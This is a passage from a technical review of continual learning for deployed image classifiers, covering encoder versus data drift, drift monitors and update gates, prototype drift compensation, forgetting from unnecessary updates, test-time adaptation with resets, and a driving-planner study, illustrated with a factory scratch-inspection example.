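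$$\mu(f_1,P_1)-\mu(f_0,P_0)=\underbrace{\mu(f_1,P_1)-\mu(f_1,P_0)}_{\text{data term}}+\underbrace{\mu(f_1,P_0)-\mu(f_0,P_0)}_{\text{encoder term}}.$$

The data term compares new and old photographs through the same encoder, and the encoder term compares two encoders on the same old photographs.

Suppose the prototype of the scratched housings was (3, 3) at installation. After an encoder update, the installation photographs average (5, 3) and this week's photographs average (5, 4). The encoder term is (2, 0) and the data term is (0, 1), so the total displacement is (2, 1), or about 2.24 units. Most of that comes from the encoder update. The two terms can also cancel. If this week's photographs had averaged (3, 3) under the new encoder, the measured displacement would be zero, although the data term would be (−2, 0).

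The split between data change and encoder change depends on which encoder measures the data. The old encoder might place this week's photographs at (3, 3.5), which gives a data term of (0, 0.5). This is half the new encoder's figure because the update doubled distances in that direction. The new encoder's figure is more relevant to the current classifier, but the old encoder's figures can be compared across updates.

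### How an update can trigger the next one

The encoder term can create a feedback loop. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a prototype is 2 units from its fixed reference, and every alarm triggers a few gradient steps. A false alarm then triggers these steps even though the housings have not changed.

1. The first update changes the encoder and moves the scratched prototype by 2.5 units.
2. In the next window the displacement is 2.5 units, so the monitor raises another alarm.
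3. The second update moves the prototype by another 1.5 units. Unless this happens to bring it back towards the reference, the displacement stays above 2 and the alarms continue.

The loop can continue until someone recomputes the reference. A monitor that tracks the rate of change with the same limit would trigger only one needless update here, because the second movement is less than 2 units.

Many existing continual-learning methods use a model's training loss or distances in its own feature space to decide when to expand it. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that both measures drift as the model learns. The paper does not count how many needless updates this causes.

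A minimum wait between retrains slows the loop. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) requires one because retraining and approval take time, but it would also limit a run of alarms caused by the model's own updates. The wait doesn't remove the false signal, though, and can delay a retrain that the model needs. Resetting the reference after each update stops the loop, but if the new reference comes from recent photographs, it will also include any drift that the update failed to handle.

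### Stale prototypes in continual learning

Continual-learning researchers first encountered the encoder term in classification. A nearest-prototype classifier makes mistakes if it compares new embeddings with prototypes from an older encoder. *Continual Prototype Evolution* (De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2020) points out that earlier methods such as iCaRL left prototypes unchanged while a network learned a task, then recomputed them from every stored example before making predictions.

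De Lange and Tuytelaars's method, CoPE, adjusts the prototypes after every batch instead. It embeds 10 new examples and 10 from a replay memory with the current encoder, adds each class's mean in the batch to an exponential moving average, and rescales the result to length 1. The replayed examples let a prototype follow changes in the encoder even when its class no longer appears in the stream. For stability, CoPE gives each new batch very little weight, so the prototypes lag behind the encoder. With a weight of 0.01, a prototype needs 69 batches containing its class to move halfway to the new class mean after a sudden shift.

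On a stream of CIFAR-10 photographs whose classes arrived in pairs, CoPE reached 48.9% accuracy, while an ordinary classifier with the same replay memory reached 39.7%. Most of this gain seems to come from the part of CoPE's loss function that also treats the other examples in a batch as temporary prototypes. Without it, accuracy fell to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and to 16.3% on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary classifier reached 18.3%. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that moving prototypes improve accuracy by themselves.

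In much of the later work, the learner can't store images and so can't recompute old prototypes, but researchers can still keep the images aside to measure the error. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, define *prototype drift* as the distance between a class's means under the old and new encoders, computed on the same images, which is the length of the encoder term. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* reports a related measurement for 90 old CIFAR-100 classes after ten rounds of training, comparing the prototypes that three methods maintained with the true class means under the final encoder. All three methods tried to correct for drift but still had errors, and the paper's own method had the smallest.

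*Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) measured how the shape of each class's cloud of embeddings changed, using the Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after shifting, rotating and scaling them to match as closely as possible. For the first classes in a CIFAR-100 stream, this distance passed 0.1, the paper's limit for roughly linear change, as soon as the network learned a second task. It later rose towards 0.35–0.40. Moving a prototype to the right place therefore doesn't fully repair the stored description of a class.

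The size of the encoder term depends heavily on the training method. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* notes that people usually update pretrained networks with a very low learning rate, so the features move only slightly and correcting for this helps little.

### Monitoring with a frozen encoder

If the monitor has its own encoder and nobody ever updates it, the encoder term is zero. LargeMonitor works this way. It passes each batch of images through a frozen DINOv3 network, a large general-purpose vision model, and keeps the embeddings of recent images in a buffer. It then compares the batch with the buffer using *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. If $\Sigma_t$ and $\Sigma_M$ are the covariance matrices of the batch and the buffer, the score is

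$$C_t=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t\Sigma_M)}{\|\Sigma_t\|_F\,\|\Sigma_M\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (The paper's formula multiplies the feature matrices in an order that works only if batch and buffer are the same size. The version here follows its description of a comparison between covariances.)

The CKA score is 1 if the embeddings in the buffer and the batch vary in the same directions and proportions. If the variances along two directions are 4 and 1 in the buffer but 1 and 4 in the batch, the score falls to 8/17, or about 0.47. Yuan and colleagues chose CKA because distances between prototypes ignore variance. But CKA ignores the mean, which it subtracts from each set first, so the score would not change if a yellowing lamp shifted every embedding by the same amount.

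A version of CUSUM accumulates falls in the score:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+(\tilde\mu_t-C_t)-\kappa_d\tilde\sigma_t\big).$$

Here $\tilde\mu_t$ is the median of recent scores and $\tilde\sigma_t$ is their median absolute deviation. When $S_t>\kappa_h\tilde\sigma_t$, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum and the baseline. Suppose the median is 0.90, the deviation is 0.02, $\kappa_d=0.5$ and $\kappa_h=4$. If the score drops to 0.85, each batch adds 0.04 to the sum, and the third batch pushes it past the limit of 0.08.

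Yuan and colleagues tested streams with new classes, overlapping classes and new visual conditions. With suitable settings, the monitor detected all the task boundaries in their main examples. On CORe50, where the same objects appear under gradually changing conditions, only the largest encoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, had no late or missed detections. Smaller encoders were enough for sharper changes.

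In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, low values of $\kappa_h$ worked well when classes changed sharply but very badly on CORe50 and the stream with overlapping classes. These results suggest that the monitor's threshold needs tuning for each dataset, although Yuan and colleagues say it does not.

They also used the alarms to adjust MVP, an existing continual-learning method. After each alarm, MVP temporarily made more or fewer gradient updates per batch. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with the monitor on streams with overlapping classes.

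| Dataset and replay memory | Average over the stream | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 68.2 → 69.9 | 64.7 → 63.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, none | 71.3 → 70.7 | 59.4 → 61.4 |
| ImageNet-R, none | 38.4 → 41.7 | 31.7 → 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 78.2 → 80.0 | 84.1 → 84.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2,000 images | 80.9 → 81.5 | 76.5 → 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R, 2,000 images | 48.1 → 51.9 | 47.3 → 49.3 |

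Of these improvements, which the paper calls consistent, only the gains in average accuracy on ImageNet-R are clear. Two of the figures fell, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The experiments also omit the most relevant comparison, the same detector running on the learner's own changing features, so they show that a monitor with a frozen encoder can work but not how much freezing the encoder contributes.

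After an alarm, LargeMonitor can also use a multimodal language model to compare images from before and after the change and classify the cause as new classes, a new visual domain, corrupted images or a false alarm. The learner then responds based on the cause. On a stream that mixed the first three causes, this raised MVP's average accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1%, but its final accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.2%.

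### What a frozen encoder can miss

A frozen encoder can't represent distinctions that the live model learned later. If the factory trains its classifier to recognize hairline marks, a general-purpose encoder may still give marked and clean housings almost identical embeddings. A frozen copy of the factory's own encoder would at least preserve the distinctions the classifier could make at installation. Either option requires running a second network on the photographs.

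A frozen encoder can also make harmless changes look large. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) argues that such an encoder can amplify changes in inputs unlike its training data. The paper compares tasks with a score based on testing each task's classifier on the other's data. In one experiment, rotating images without changing their labels raised this score to 0.80, which suggested a new task even though the labelling rule was the same.

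The stored reference must stay fixed too. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) froze an encoder but re-estimated the distribution of normal embeddings as new product categories arrived, and this alone caused forgetting of up to 1.8 percentage points. LargeMonitor's reference is a moving buffer of recent images, so slow drift can enter the buffer before the score falls far. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector struggles with very gradual shifts, especially with smaller encoders.

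Freezing the live encoder as well would solve the problem for both the classifier and the monitor. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) freezes its encoder because a stored prototype could end up in a region with a different meaning if the encoder changed. But freezing limits what the model can learn. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tied a network's embeddings to their old values during replay and found that the network then learned later tasks less well.

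### Re-embedding stored examples

If the factory keeps its reference photographs, it can measure both terms:

1. Before an update, average the embeddings of the reference photographs under the old encoder.
2. After the update, embed the same photographs with the new encoder and average them again. The difference from step 1 is the encoder term.
3. Average the new encoder's embeddings of recent photographs. The difference from step 2 is the data term.

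Because the first two steps use the same photographs, most of the sampling noise cancels. With $n$ photographs, the expected squared error of the encoder term is $\operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{Cov}[f_1(x)-f_0(x)])/n$, which is zero if the update shifts every embedding equally. The data term compares different photographs, so it still has the usual noise floor.

A monitor that only needs the data term can skip the first step. Lamaakal and colleagues embed the reference and recent windows with the current model and compare them by MMD. This retains any distinctions the model has learned since installation. But an update can also stretch or shrink the embedding space, which may make a fixed alarm threshold unsuitable. A permutation test on the new embeddings avoids this problem.

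The main drawback of storing reference photographs is the memory they need. For each class, a thousand uncompressed 224 × 224 pixel colour photographs take up about 150 MB, nearly 600 times as much as their 64-dimensional embeddings. Privacy rules may also forbid storing them in some applications. The reference photographs should not also serve as replay examples, because training on them could move their embeddings differently from those of similar photographs outside the training set.

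*Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces storage by replacing the original training set with a few synthetic images, optimized so that a model trained on them performs well on the real data. As the deployed model adapts to corrupted photographs, it re-embeds the synthetic images for every batch. In a stream of changing corruptions, this gave an error rate of 13.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.2% for static prototypes. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 0.3 points. The method needs the full training data beforehand, and the embeddings of the synthetic images may not move exactly as those of real images do.

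Kong, Oh and Shin (2026), in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, store no images. Their system has a frozen backbone network, with a small trainable encoder $g$ and a predictor $q$ on top. For each class and visual domain, it keeps two average feature vectors from the backbone. One of them, $\nu$, mainly describes context such as background and style. From this context, the predictor estimates the features that identify the class. After an update, the system passes $\nu$ through the current encoder and predictor and measures the cosine distance from a fixed anchor $a$ for the class:

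$$\delta=1-\cos\big(q(g(\nu)),\,a\big).$$

This works because the backbone never changes, so $\nu$ remains valid. But $\delta$ is generally above zero even before an update, because the predictor is imperfect and each class has a single anchor for all its domains. An operator would have to subtract that starting value to isolate the encoder's movement.

### Estimating the encoder's movement

*Drift compensation* estimates the encoder term without examples of the old classes. The usual approach passes current images through the old and new encoders, learns a function that turns old embeddings into new ones, and applies it to the stored prototypes. In *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026) propose HopDC, which does not need to train such a function. It is named after the Hopfield network, a model of associative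 memory.

HopDC uses 1,024 unlabelled images as anchors, together with images from the current task. It works as follows:

1. Embed every anchor with the old and new encoders, and record how far and in what direction it moved.
2. Draw artificial embeddings of an old class from a normal distribution with the class's stored mean and covariance.
3. Find the 400 anchors most similar to each artificial embedding under the old encoder.
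4. Average the movements of those anchors, with weights proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$, where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity to anchor $i$ and $\tau=0.05$.
5. Add this average to the artificial embedding, then recompute the mean and covariance of the class.

Suppose three anchors have similarities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and have moved by (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, 0). Their weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0, so the estimated movement is (1.88, 0.12).

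The estimate is accurate if nearby points in the embedding space move in similar ways. Rao and colleagues prove that the error is at most $L$ times the weighted average distance to the anchors, where $L$ limits how quickly the movement changes across the space. The bound is loose if the old class lies far from every anchor. For example, photographs of everyday objects may be poor anchors for scratched metal. $L$ is also unknown in practice, so an operator can't calculate the bound.

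The table shows final accuracy, averaged over four image datasets, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| How the encoder learned | Without HopDC | With HopDC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.6% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing old features | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| The same penalty, with small low-rank updates | 84.7% | 84.8% |

Compensation helps most when training does little to limit changes in the encoder, but it can also lower accuracy. With low-rank updates and no penalty, HopDC reduced final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.1% to 87.6%.

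HopDC adds little computation, and its accuracy hardly changed when it used only 256 anchors. Methods that learn a correction can add more. Xu and Krawczyk measured about 200 seconds of training per task for a simple baseline and more than 260 for LDC, which trains a separate network to move the prototypes. HopDC needs a clear boundary between the old and new encoders, which exists when a factory updates its model occasionally but not when the model learns from every batch.

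A drift monitor cannot distinguish an error in the compensation from a change in the data. Errors also build up, because each correction starts from the previous estimate. If every update adds an independent error of 0.5 units, the typical error after 16 updates is 2 units, enough to trigger the alarm in the earlier example. Keeping even 20 real photographs per class would help detect these errors, because re-embedding the same photographs measures the encoder's movement with relatively little noise.

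## How unnecessary updates cause forgetting

When a false alarm triggers an update, the model already fits the data, so the update can barely improve it but still changes its parameters. The harm depends on how far the parameters move and on whether training on the recent data moves them back.

### How small errors add up

Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on its old data when its parameters are $\theta$. Loss here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. A well-trained model sits near a minimum of $L$, where the slope is roughly zero, so a small parameter change $\delta$ raises the loss by about

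$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving a distance $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by $h\delta^2/2$, so moving ten times as far raises it a hundred times as much.

Suppose each update moves the parameter by $\eta\xi_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise comes from the accident of which examples were in the batch. If the updates are independent, their variances add up, so after $N$ updates the expected squared movement is $N\eta^2\sigma^2$ and the expected rise in loss is

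$$\tfrac12\,hN\eta^2\sigma^2.$$

For many parameters at once, this becomes $\tfrac12N\eta^2\operatorname{tr}(HC)$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

If the factory updated its classifier after every housing, it would make nearly 10,000 updates in a shift. A gate that blocked 93% of them would leave about 700. With $h=\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, 10,000 updates add 0.5 to the loss, which multiplies the typical probability of the true label by 0.61 and so lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.58. With 700 updates, the loss rises by 0.035 and the probability falls only to 0.92.

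This calculation assumes that the model starts at a minimum, that the total movement stays small enough for the quadratic formula to hold, and that the step size never shrinks. The most important assumption is that nothing in the recent data pushes the parameter back.

### When recent data correct the noise

If the recent data also depend on this parameter, their gradient pulls it back towards the minimum. Let $h_c$ be the curvature of the loss on the recent data. Each update then gives

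$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\eta h_c)\,\delta_t+\eta\xi_t,$$

and the variance of $\delta$ levels off at about $\eta\sigma^2/(2h_c)$. The table shows the expected rise in loss on the old data, whose own curvature is 1 throughout.

| Curvature on recent data | After 700 updates | After 10,000 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

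In the last row, the data has not changed at all, and the unnecessary updates do almost no harm. Even 10,000 of them are no worse than 700. The risk comes from changing parameters that matter for the old data but hardly affect the recent data. For example, if the belt has carried only black housings for a month, these could include the parameters that detect scratches on silver metal.

Even the first two rows may be too pessimistic for plain gradient descent with correct labels. An example that hardly depends on a parameter adds little noise to it as well as little correction. In a well-specified model, the noise variance is proportional to $h_c$, so the limit is 0.0025 for every positive $h_c$, though the approach is slow when $h_c$ is small. Steady accumulation therefore needs another source of movement. The optimizer Adam can be one, because it divides each parameter's gradient by that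 gradient's recent typical size, so a parameter with tiny, noisy gradients takes steps about as large as any other.

Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, analyse an unchanging stream in a similar way. Their method keeps a model up to date by removing the influence of the oldest chunk of data and then training on the newest. If removal adds an error of at most $\epsilon_u$ and training adds at most $\epsilon_f$, the distance $e_t$ from the best parameters satisfies

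$$e_t\le(1-\eta\mu)(e_{t-1}+\epsilon_u)+\epsilon_f,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The bound levels off at $\big((1-\eta\mu)\epsilon_u+\epsilon_f\big)/(\eta\mu)$. With $\eta\mu=0.1$, $\epsilon_u=0.02$ and $\epsilon_f=0.03$, that is 0.48, nearly ten times the error that one update can add. A model that starts out perfect can therefore get worse for a while even though the data never change. But the analysis assumes that $\mu$ is positive, so the recent data correct every direction at least a little. Neural networks generally violate this assumption, and the directions it rules out are the ones where forgetting would build up.

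### Biased updates

Errors that always point in the same direction accumulate faster than random errors, which partly cancel. If every update in the example also includes a constant push of 0.1 before multiplication by the step size, the push moves the parameter by 0.7 over 700 updates and adds 0.245 to the loss. This is seven times what the noise adds, although the push is a tenth as large as a typical noise term. Without correction, the loss from a constant push grows with the square of the number of updates.

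Updating on recent data that lacks a class pushes down the model's scores for that class. Each training example lowers the scores of all classes except its own, so every example in a batch without scratched housings lowers the score for "scratched". If 2% of housings are scratched, a random batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no scratched ones.

A small buffer of recent data causes problems even when it contains every class. Suppose an update fits $d$ parameters completely to $n$ recent examples. In each direction, the fitted value has a variance of about $1/(hn)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. This adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected loss per direction, or $d/(2n)$ in total. For 100 parameters, the total is 0.1 with 500 examples and 0.001 with 50,000. Replacing a model that learned from 50,000 photographs with one that learned from last week's 500 therefore makes predictions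 worse, even if last week's photographs were typical. Every such update incurs this extra loss, but the loss doesn't accumulate if each fit starts afresh. The formula requires a well-specified model and many more examples than parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to a large network.

Wrong pseudo-labels are probably worse than either, because a classifier that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them and makes them more often.

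### The stability gap

Accuracy on old data can also fall sharply at the start of an update and then partly recover, a temporary drop that researchers call the *stability gap*. In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Harun and Kanan (2024) took a network that could recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and taught it 365 kinds of scene in five sessions. Each session had 600 training steps that mixed old and new images. Accuracy on the old classes fell sharply when a session began, then rose slowly but never fully recovered.

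Tests that run only at the end of each session miss most of this dip, but users of a deployed model may see it. An update of just a few gradient steps may stop near the bottom of the dip, and if the model keeps answering while it trains, users get the bad answers.

Harun and Kanan found evidence for two causes of the stability gap. The output weights for new classes start at random values, which produces a large loss and large gradients, and the network's hidden layers change too freely. Setting each new class's output weights to the class's average normalized embedding, a kind of prototype, reduced the first problem. Training only small low-rank additions to the hidden layers (LoRA) reduced the second. A needless update on familiar classes doesn't add random output weights, so its gap should be smaller.

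Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, tie the damage directly to how far the parameters move. For a classifier that compares embeddings with class descriptions such as prototypes, define the *margin* as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. If no score changes by more than $C_s$ times the distance moved, the margin can shrink by at most

$$2C_s\,\|\theta-\theta^\star\|,$$

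where $\theta^\star$ are the parameters before the update. The factor of 2 is there because the true class can lose score while a rival gains it. With $C_s=1.5$ and a margin of 0.3, no movement shorter than 0.1 can change the verdict.

Their optimizer, also called STABLE, therefore sets a budget for this distance and pulls the parameters back more strongly when they exceed it. On a stream of 100 tasks with two new classes each, ordinary LoRA training with Adam reached a final accuracy of 0.66%, and adding STABLE raised this to 73.12%. With ten tasks and a different base network, training without STABLE still reached 64.34%, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the number of task switches. Stale prototypes may explain part of the collapse, because the classifier apparently computes each prototype only when its class arrives. Every task brought new classes, so none of these updates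 was unnecessary.

### Models that adapt to every batch

*Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model on every batch without labels, which makes it a good test of whether damage accumulates. *SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen such methods on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The corruptions came one after another, each in 50 batches of 200 images, for a total of 750 batches.

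The oldest method, TENT, adjusts a network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. On the first corruption, it cut the error rate from 73.0% to 37.3%. By the last one, JPEG compression, 750 small updates had raised its error rate to 93.7%, compared with 41.2% for the original model without any updates.

The experiments also tested a version that reset the model to its original parameters whenever the corruption changed. Comparing the two versions shows how much the accumulated updates hurt or helped. The original model's average error rate was 46.4%.

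| Method | Error with a reset at each new corruption | Error without resets |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 31.1% | 62.2% |
| CoTTA | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| ROID | 30.4% | 29.3% |
| SloMo-Fast (full version) | 30.1% | 27.9% |

Accumulated updates doubled TENT's error rate but slightly reduced the error rates of the other three methods, which all have safeguards that hold the model near its original parameters or average out its changes. CoTTA and SloMo-Fast, for example, randomly restore some weights to their original values, which acts like the restoring pull in the derivation. Constant updating therefore doesn't have to harm a model, even without labels. The size of the effect for TENT is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper reports TENT's error rate on ImageNet-C, a similar benchmark, as both 82.5% and 62.6% for what appears to be the same setting.

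SloMo-Fast trains one student network with two teachers. The fast teacher is a moving average of the student. For each class, the method builds a prototype by averaging the fast teacher's embeddings that are confident and pass a sensitivity check. The slow teacher learns to place its embeddings near those prototypes, so that images of the same class have similar embeddings even when the images are corrupted in different ways.

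Iftee and colleagues also define a forgetting ratio. If $a_{j,l}$ is accuracy on corruption $j$ after adaptation to corruption $l$, the ratio after the $k$-th corruption is

$$F_k=\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\max_{l<k}a_{j,l}-a_{j,k}\Big).$$

Forgetting is the drop from the best earlier accuracy to the current accuracy, while backward transfer is the change from the accuracy just after learning. If accuracy on the first corruption goes from 80% to 84% and then to 75%, forgetting is 9 points but backward transfer is −5 points. To measure forgetting directly, Iftee and colleagues tracked accuracy on the first corruption as the models went through all 15. This accuracy fell progressively for TENT, CoTTA and ROID, and fell most slowly for SloMo-Fast's slow teacher. So CoTTA and ROID improved on current images while losing accuracy on earlier ones.

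### Resetting the model

An operator can erase accumulated errors by restoring the original parameters. A simple method called RDumb does this after every 1,000 updates. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a fixed interval triggers resets regardless of the model's condition, and that a full reset erases the useful things the model has learned. In their tests, RDumb's accuracy dropped abruptly after each reset and took time to recover.

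They watch for *model collapse*, in which the model ends up assigning nearly all inputs to a few classes. Let $\hat p_c$ be the probability of class $c$ that results from averaging the model's raw outputs over a batch. Their signal is

$$\mathcal C_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\ln\hat p_c,$$

which rises as the predictions concentrate. With four classes it is −1.39 if all are equally likely and −0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. On CCC-Hard, a long stream of gradually changing corruptions, this signal had a correlation of 0.88 in strength with accuracy.

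When the signal exceeds its moving average, the method resets some layers, starting from the output, because wrong labels corrupt the last layers first. The bigger the excess, the more layers it resets. It also penalizes changes to parameters that were important for earlier data by adding $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$, where $\bar\theta$ is an average of earlier parameters and $F_i$ is an estimate of importance called Fisher information. Near a good solution, $F_i$ approximates the curvature, so the penalty is close to the quadratic formula for forgetting.

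Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard, presumably in relative terms. However, their trigger would probably also reset healthy models. The moving average starts at a deliberately high value and then falls towards the signal's normal level, where an ordinary fluctuation is enough to cross it. A batch that really does contain mostly one class would also trigger a reset. On the factory line, where 98% of housings are good, predictions concentrated in one class are normal.

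Whether resets help also depends on whether old conditions return. Iftee and colleagues argue that a reset throws away knowledge the model will need again. On a benchmark with recurring corruptions, they measured an error rate on CIFAR-100-C of 40.5% for Lim and colleagues' reset method and 26.9% for SloMo-Fast. But they designed that benchmark themselves, and Lim and colleagues report good results for their method on repeating corruptions.

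### Damage to a driving planner

The clearest recent measurements of harm from updates with true labels come from driving. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) started with two deployed planners, which are networks that choose a car's path using a map and the positions of nearby road users. They updated each planner on recorded human driving from seven groups of situations, one group at a time, and tested it on all seven after each group. A full run used 413,939 samples and 32,420 gradient updates.

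One group, called "stationary", caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. The name comes from a label for cars standing in traffic, not from an unchanging data distribution. The label fits only 4% of the group's training samples, so the group is a mixture of situations.

The researchers measured error as the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, which was 2.98 metres for the deployed planner. When they trained only small added modules called adapters, the update on the stationary group increased the error on the other six groups by 7.9 to 9.9 metres, whether the group came first, fourth or last. When another update followed, it undid most of the damage. Much of the old knowledge was therefore still in the network or easy to relearn, and the final score depended heavily on which group came last.

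In another run, each group had only 10,000 samples. The stationary update took 800 gradient steps instead of 7,820, but it still added 3.94 metres. If random noise caused the damage, a tenth of the steps should do about a tenth of the damage. The smaller run did half as much damage as the larger one, which suggests a systematic pull towards the new group, although the smaller run also changed the training before that update. The training recipe may also have contributed, since the deployed planner used averaged weights and the updates did not.

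The version with replay stored 512 samples from each completed group. When the stationary group came last, replay removed 98.8% of the increase. When that group came first, replay removed none of it because the memory was still empty. An operator who relies on replay should therefore fill the memory from the original training data before the first update.

Even with replay, the updates brought no measurable benefit. In 20-second simulations where the car follows the planner's decisions, none of the main runs clearly beat the deployed planner on average. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the deployed Diffusion Planner scored 0.851, and the version updated with replay, ending with the stationary group, scored 0.820.

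Backward transfer missed much of the harm to the other planner, PlanTF. Over 12 runs, PlanTF's simulation score averaged 0.135 below the deployed model's, but backward transfer averaged only −0.007. Most of the loss was already present when the planner finished learning each group, and backward transfer counts only changes after that point. An average can also hide changes in individual cases. Between learning a group and the end of training, the updated PlanTF models began failing 116 scenarios they had passed and began passing 117 they had failed. An operator should compare every update with the deployed model, case by case.

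### Updating on familiar data

PlanTF's first update comes closest to being unnecessary. The planner had already trained on 300,000 samples from three groups, and the update trained it on one of those groups again. This update accounted for 44% to 93% of the total drop in simulation score up to the point where each group had just been learned. When all parameters were trainable, the score fell from 0.528 to 0.311.

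That is a large loss from familiar material, but the update used only one group of data, whereas the original training mixed three. This is another form of the missing-class problem. Li, Mao and colleagues also suspect that the network's normalization layers contributed to the fall.

The other experiments are less like an unnecessary update because they introduced new corruptions or new classes. None of them updates a model on fresh data from its original distribution and compares it with an untouched copy. The evidence that updates can cause forgetting is strong, but the evidence that they do so when nothing has changed is mostly theoretical. The derivation predicts a small loss that soon levels off if every batch covers the whole distribution and the labels are right, but a growing loss if the batches are narrow or the labels come from the model. A factory could test this easily by running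 its update rule on photographs from a month without drift and checking the updated model on an old test set.

### Replay and useful forgetting

Replay works in the derivation for the same reason it worked in the driving experiment. If a fifth of every batch comes from memory, the old data keep at least a fifth of their usual restoring pull, even in directions that the recent data don't touch. In the earlier example, the loss then levels off at 0.0125 instead of reaching 0.5 after 10,000 updates. This assumes that the memory represents the old data well. If it holds only a few photographs, the model can memorize them and forget the rest.

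With enough replay, updates can improve performance on old tasks. Harun and Kanan's method raised accuracy on the original ImageNet classes when old and new classes arrived in random order instead of one group after another. Tests of a system called OCLADS also give some direct support for frequent updating, since updating on every batch scored best. The case for skipping updates is therefore strongest when replay is impossible, for example because privacy rules forbid storing images, or when the labels are unreliable.

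A model should forget some knowledge, however. After the factory's customer tightens the specification, replaying stored examples of hairline marks labelled "good" trains the model on the wrong rule at every update. Contradictory replay had the same effect in the digit experiments of Cossu and colleagues. Harun and Kanan describe the food-delivery company GrubHub, where customers' preferences changed so quickly that forgetting the old ones was desirable. Online updates there cut training costs 45-fold compared with daily retraining.

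Woźniak and colleagues deliberately make the model unlearn old chunks of data. They show that after a sudden drift, once the window of $K$ chunks contains only new data, the model's expected loss exceeds that of a full retrain by at most about $\frac{\beta}{2}(K\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error added by each chunk replacement and $\beta$ is the largest curvature. With ten chunks, an error of 0.02 per replacement and a curvature of 1, the excess is at most about 0.02.

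Replay can also be used to forget selectively. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2026) studies streams in which a known class comes back with a permanently different appearance, such as when a classifier that learned cats from kittens is later shown adult cats. Its method monitors each class separately, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's uncertainty. When a class has drifted, the method replaces that class's outdated examples in the replay memory with a small number of newly labelled ones, and keeps the other classes' examples.

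They tested the method on altered versions of four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to the paper, it matched the accuracy of full retraining on newly labelled data with orders of magnitude fewer labels and less computation. This is good evidence that the contents of the memory matter as much as its size. But the detector responds only to changes in the images, so it would miss the tightened specification. Someone would have to tell the system which stored labels were now wrong.

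The method also relies on the change being permanent. If the factory deleted its ordinary photographs each December because the low winter sun had changed how the housings looked, it would need them again in spring. Archiving them takes only some disk space and lets the factory use them again.

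## Rules that switch online updates on and off

One way to limit forgetting is to skip updates a model does not need. A *gate* is a rule that allows or blocks each update according to a monitored signal. Gates differ mainly in the signal used, which can be the distance between current and normal features, the speed at which that distance grows, accumulated errors, or the measured effect of a trial update.

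### Level and rate

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update*, designed a gate for object detectors, which find and label every object in an image. Their detector adapts to bad weather and camera faults without labels, by training small added modules until the features of new images resemble those of the training images. The gate uses the remaining gap between the two. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training features and $\mu_t$ is a running mean of recent ones, the gap is

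$$L_t=\tfrac12(\mu_t-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_0),$$

which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. The detector updates on a batch if

$$\frac{L_t}{L_{\text{in}}}>1.1\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{L_t}{\bar L_t}>1.05.$$

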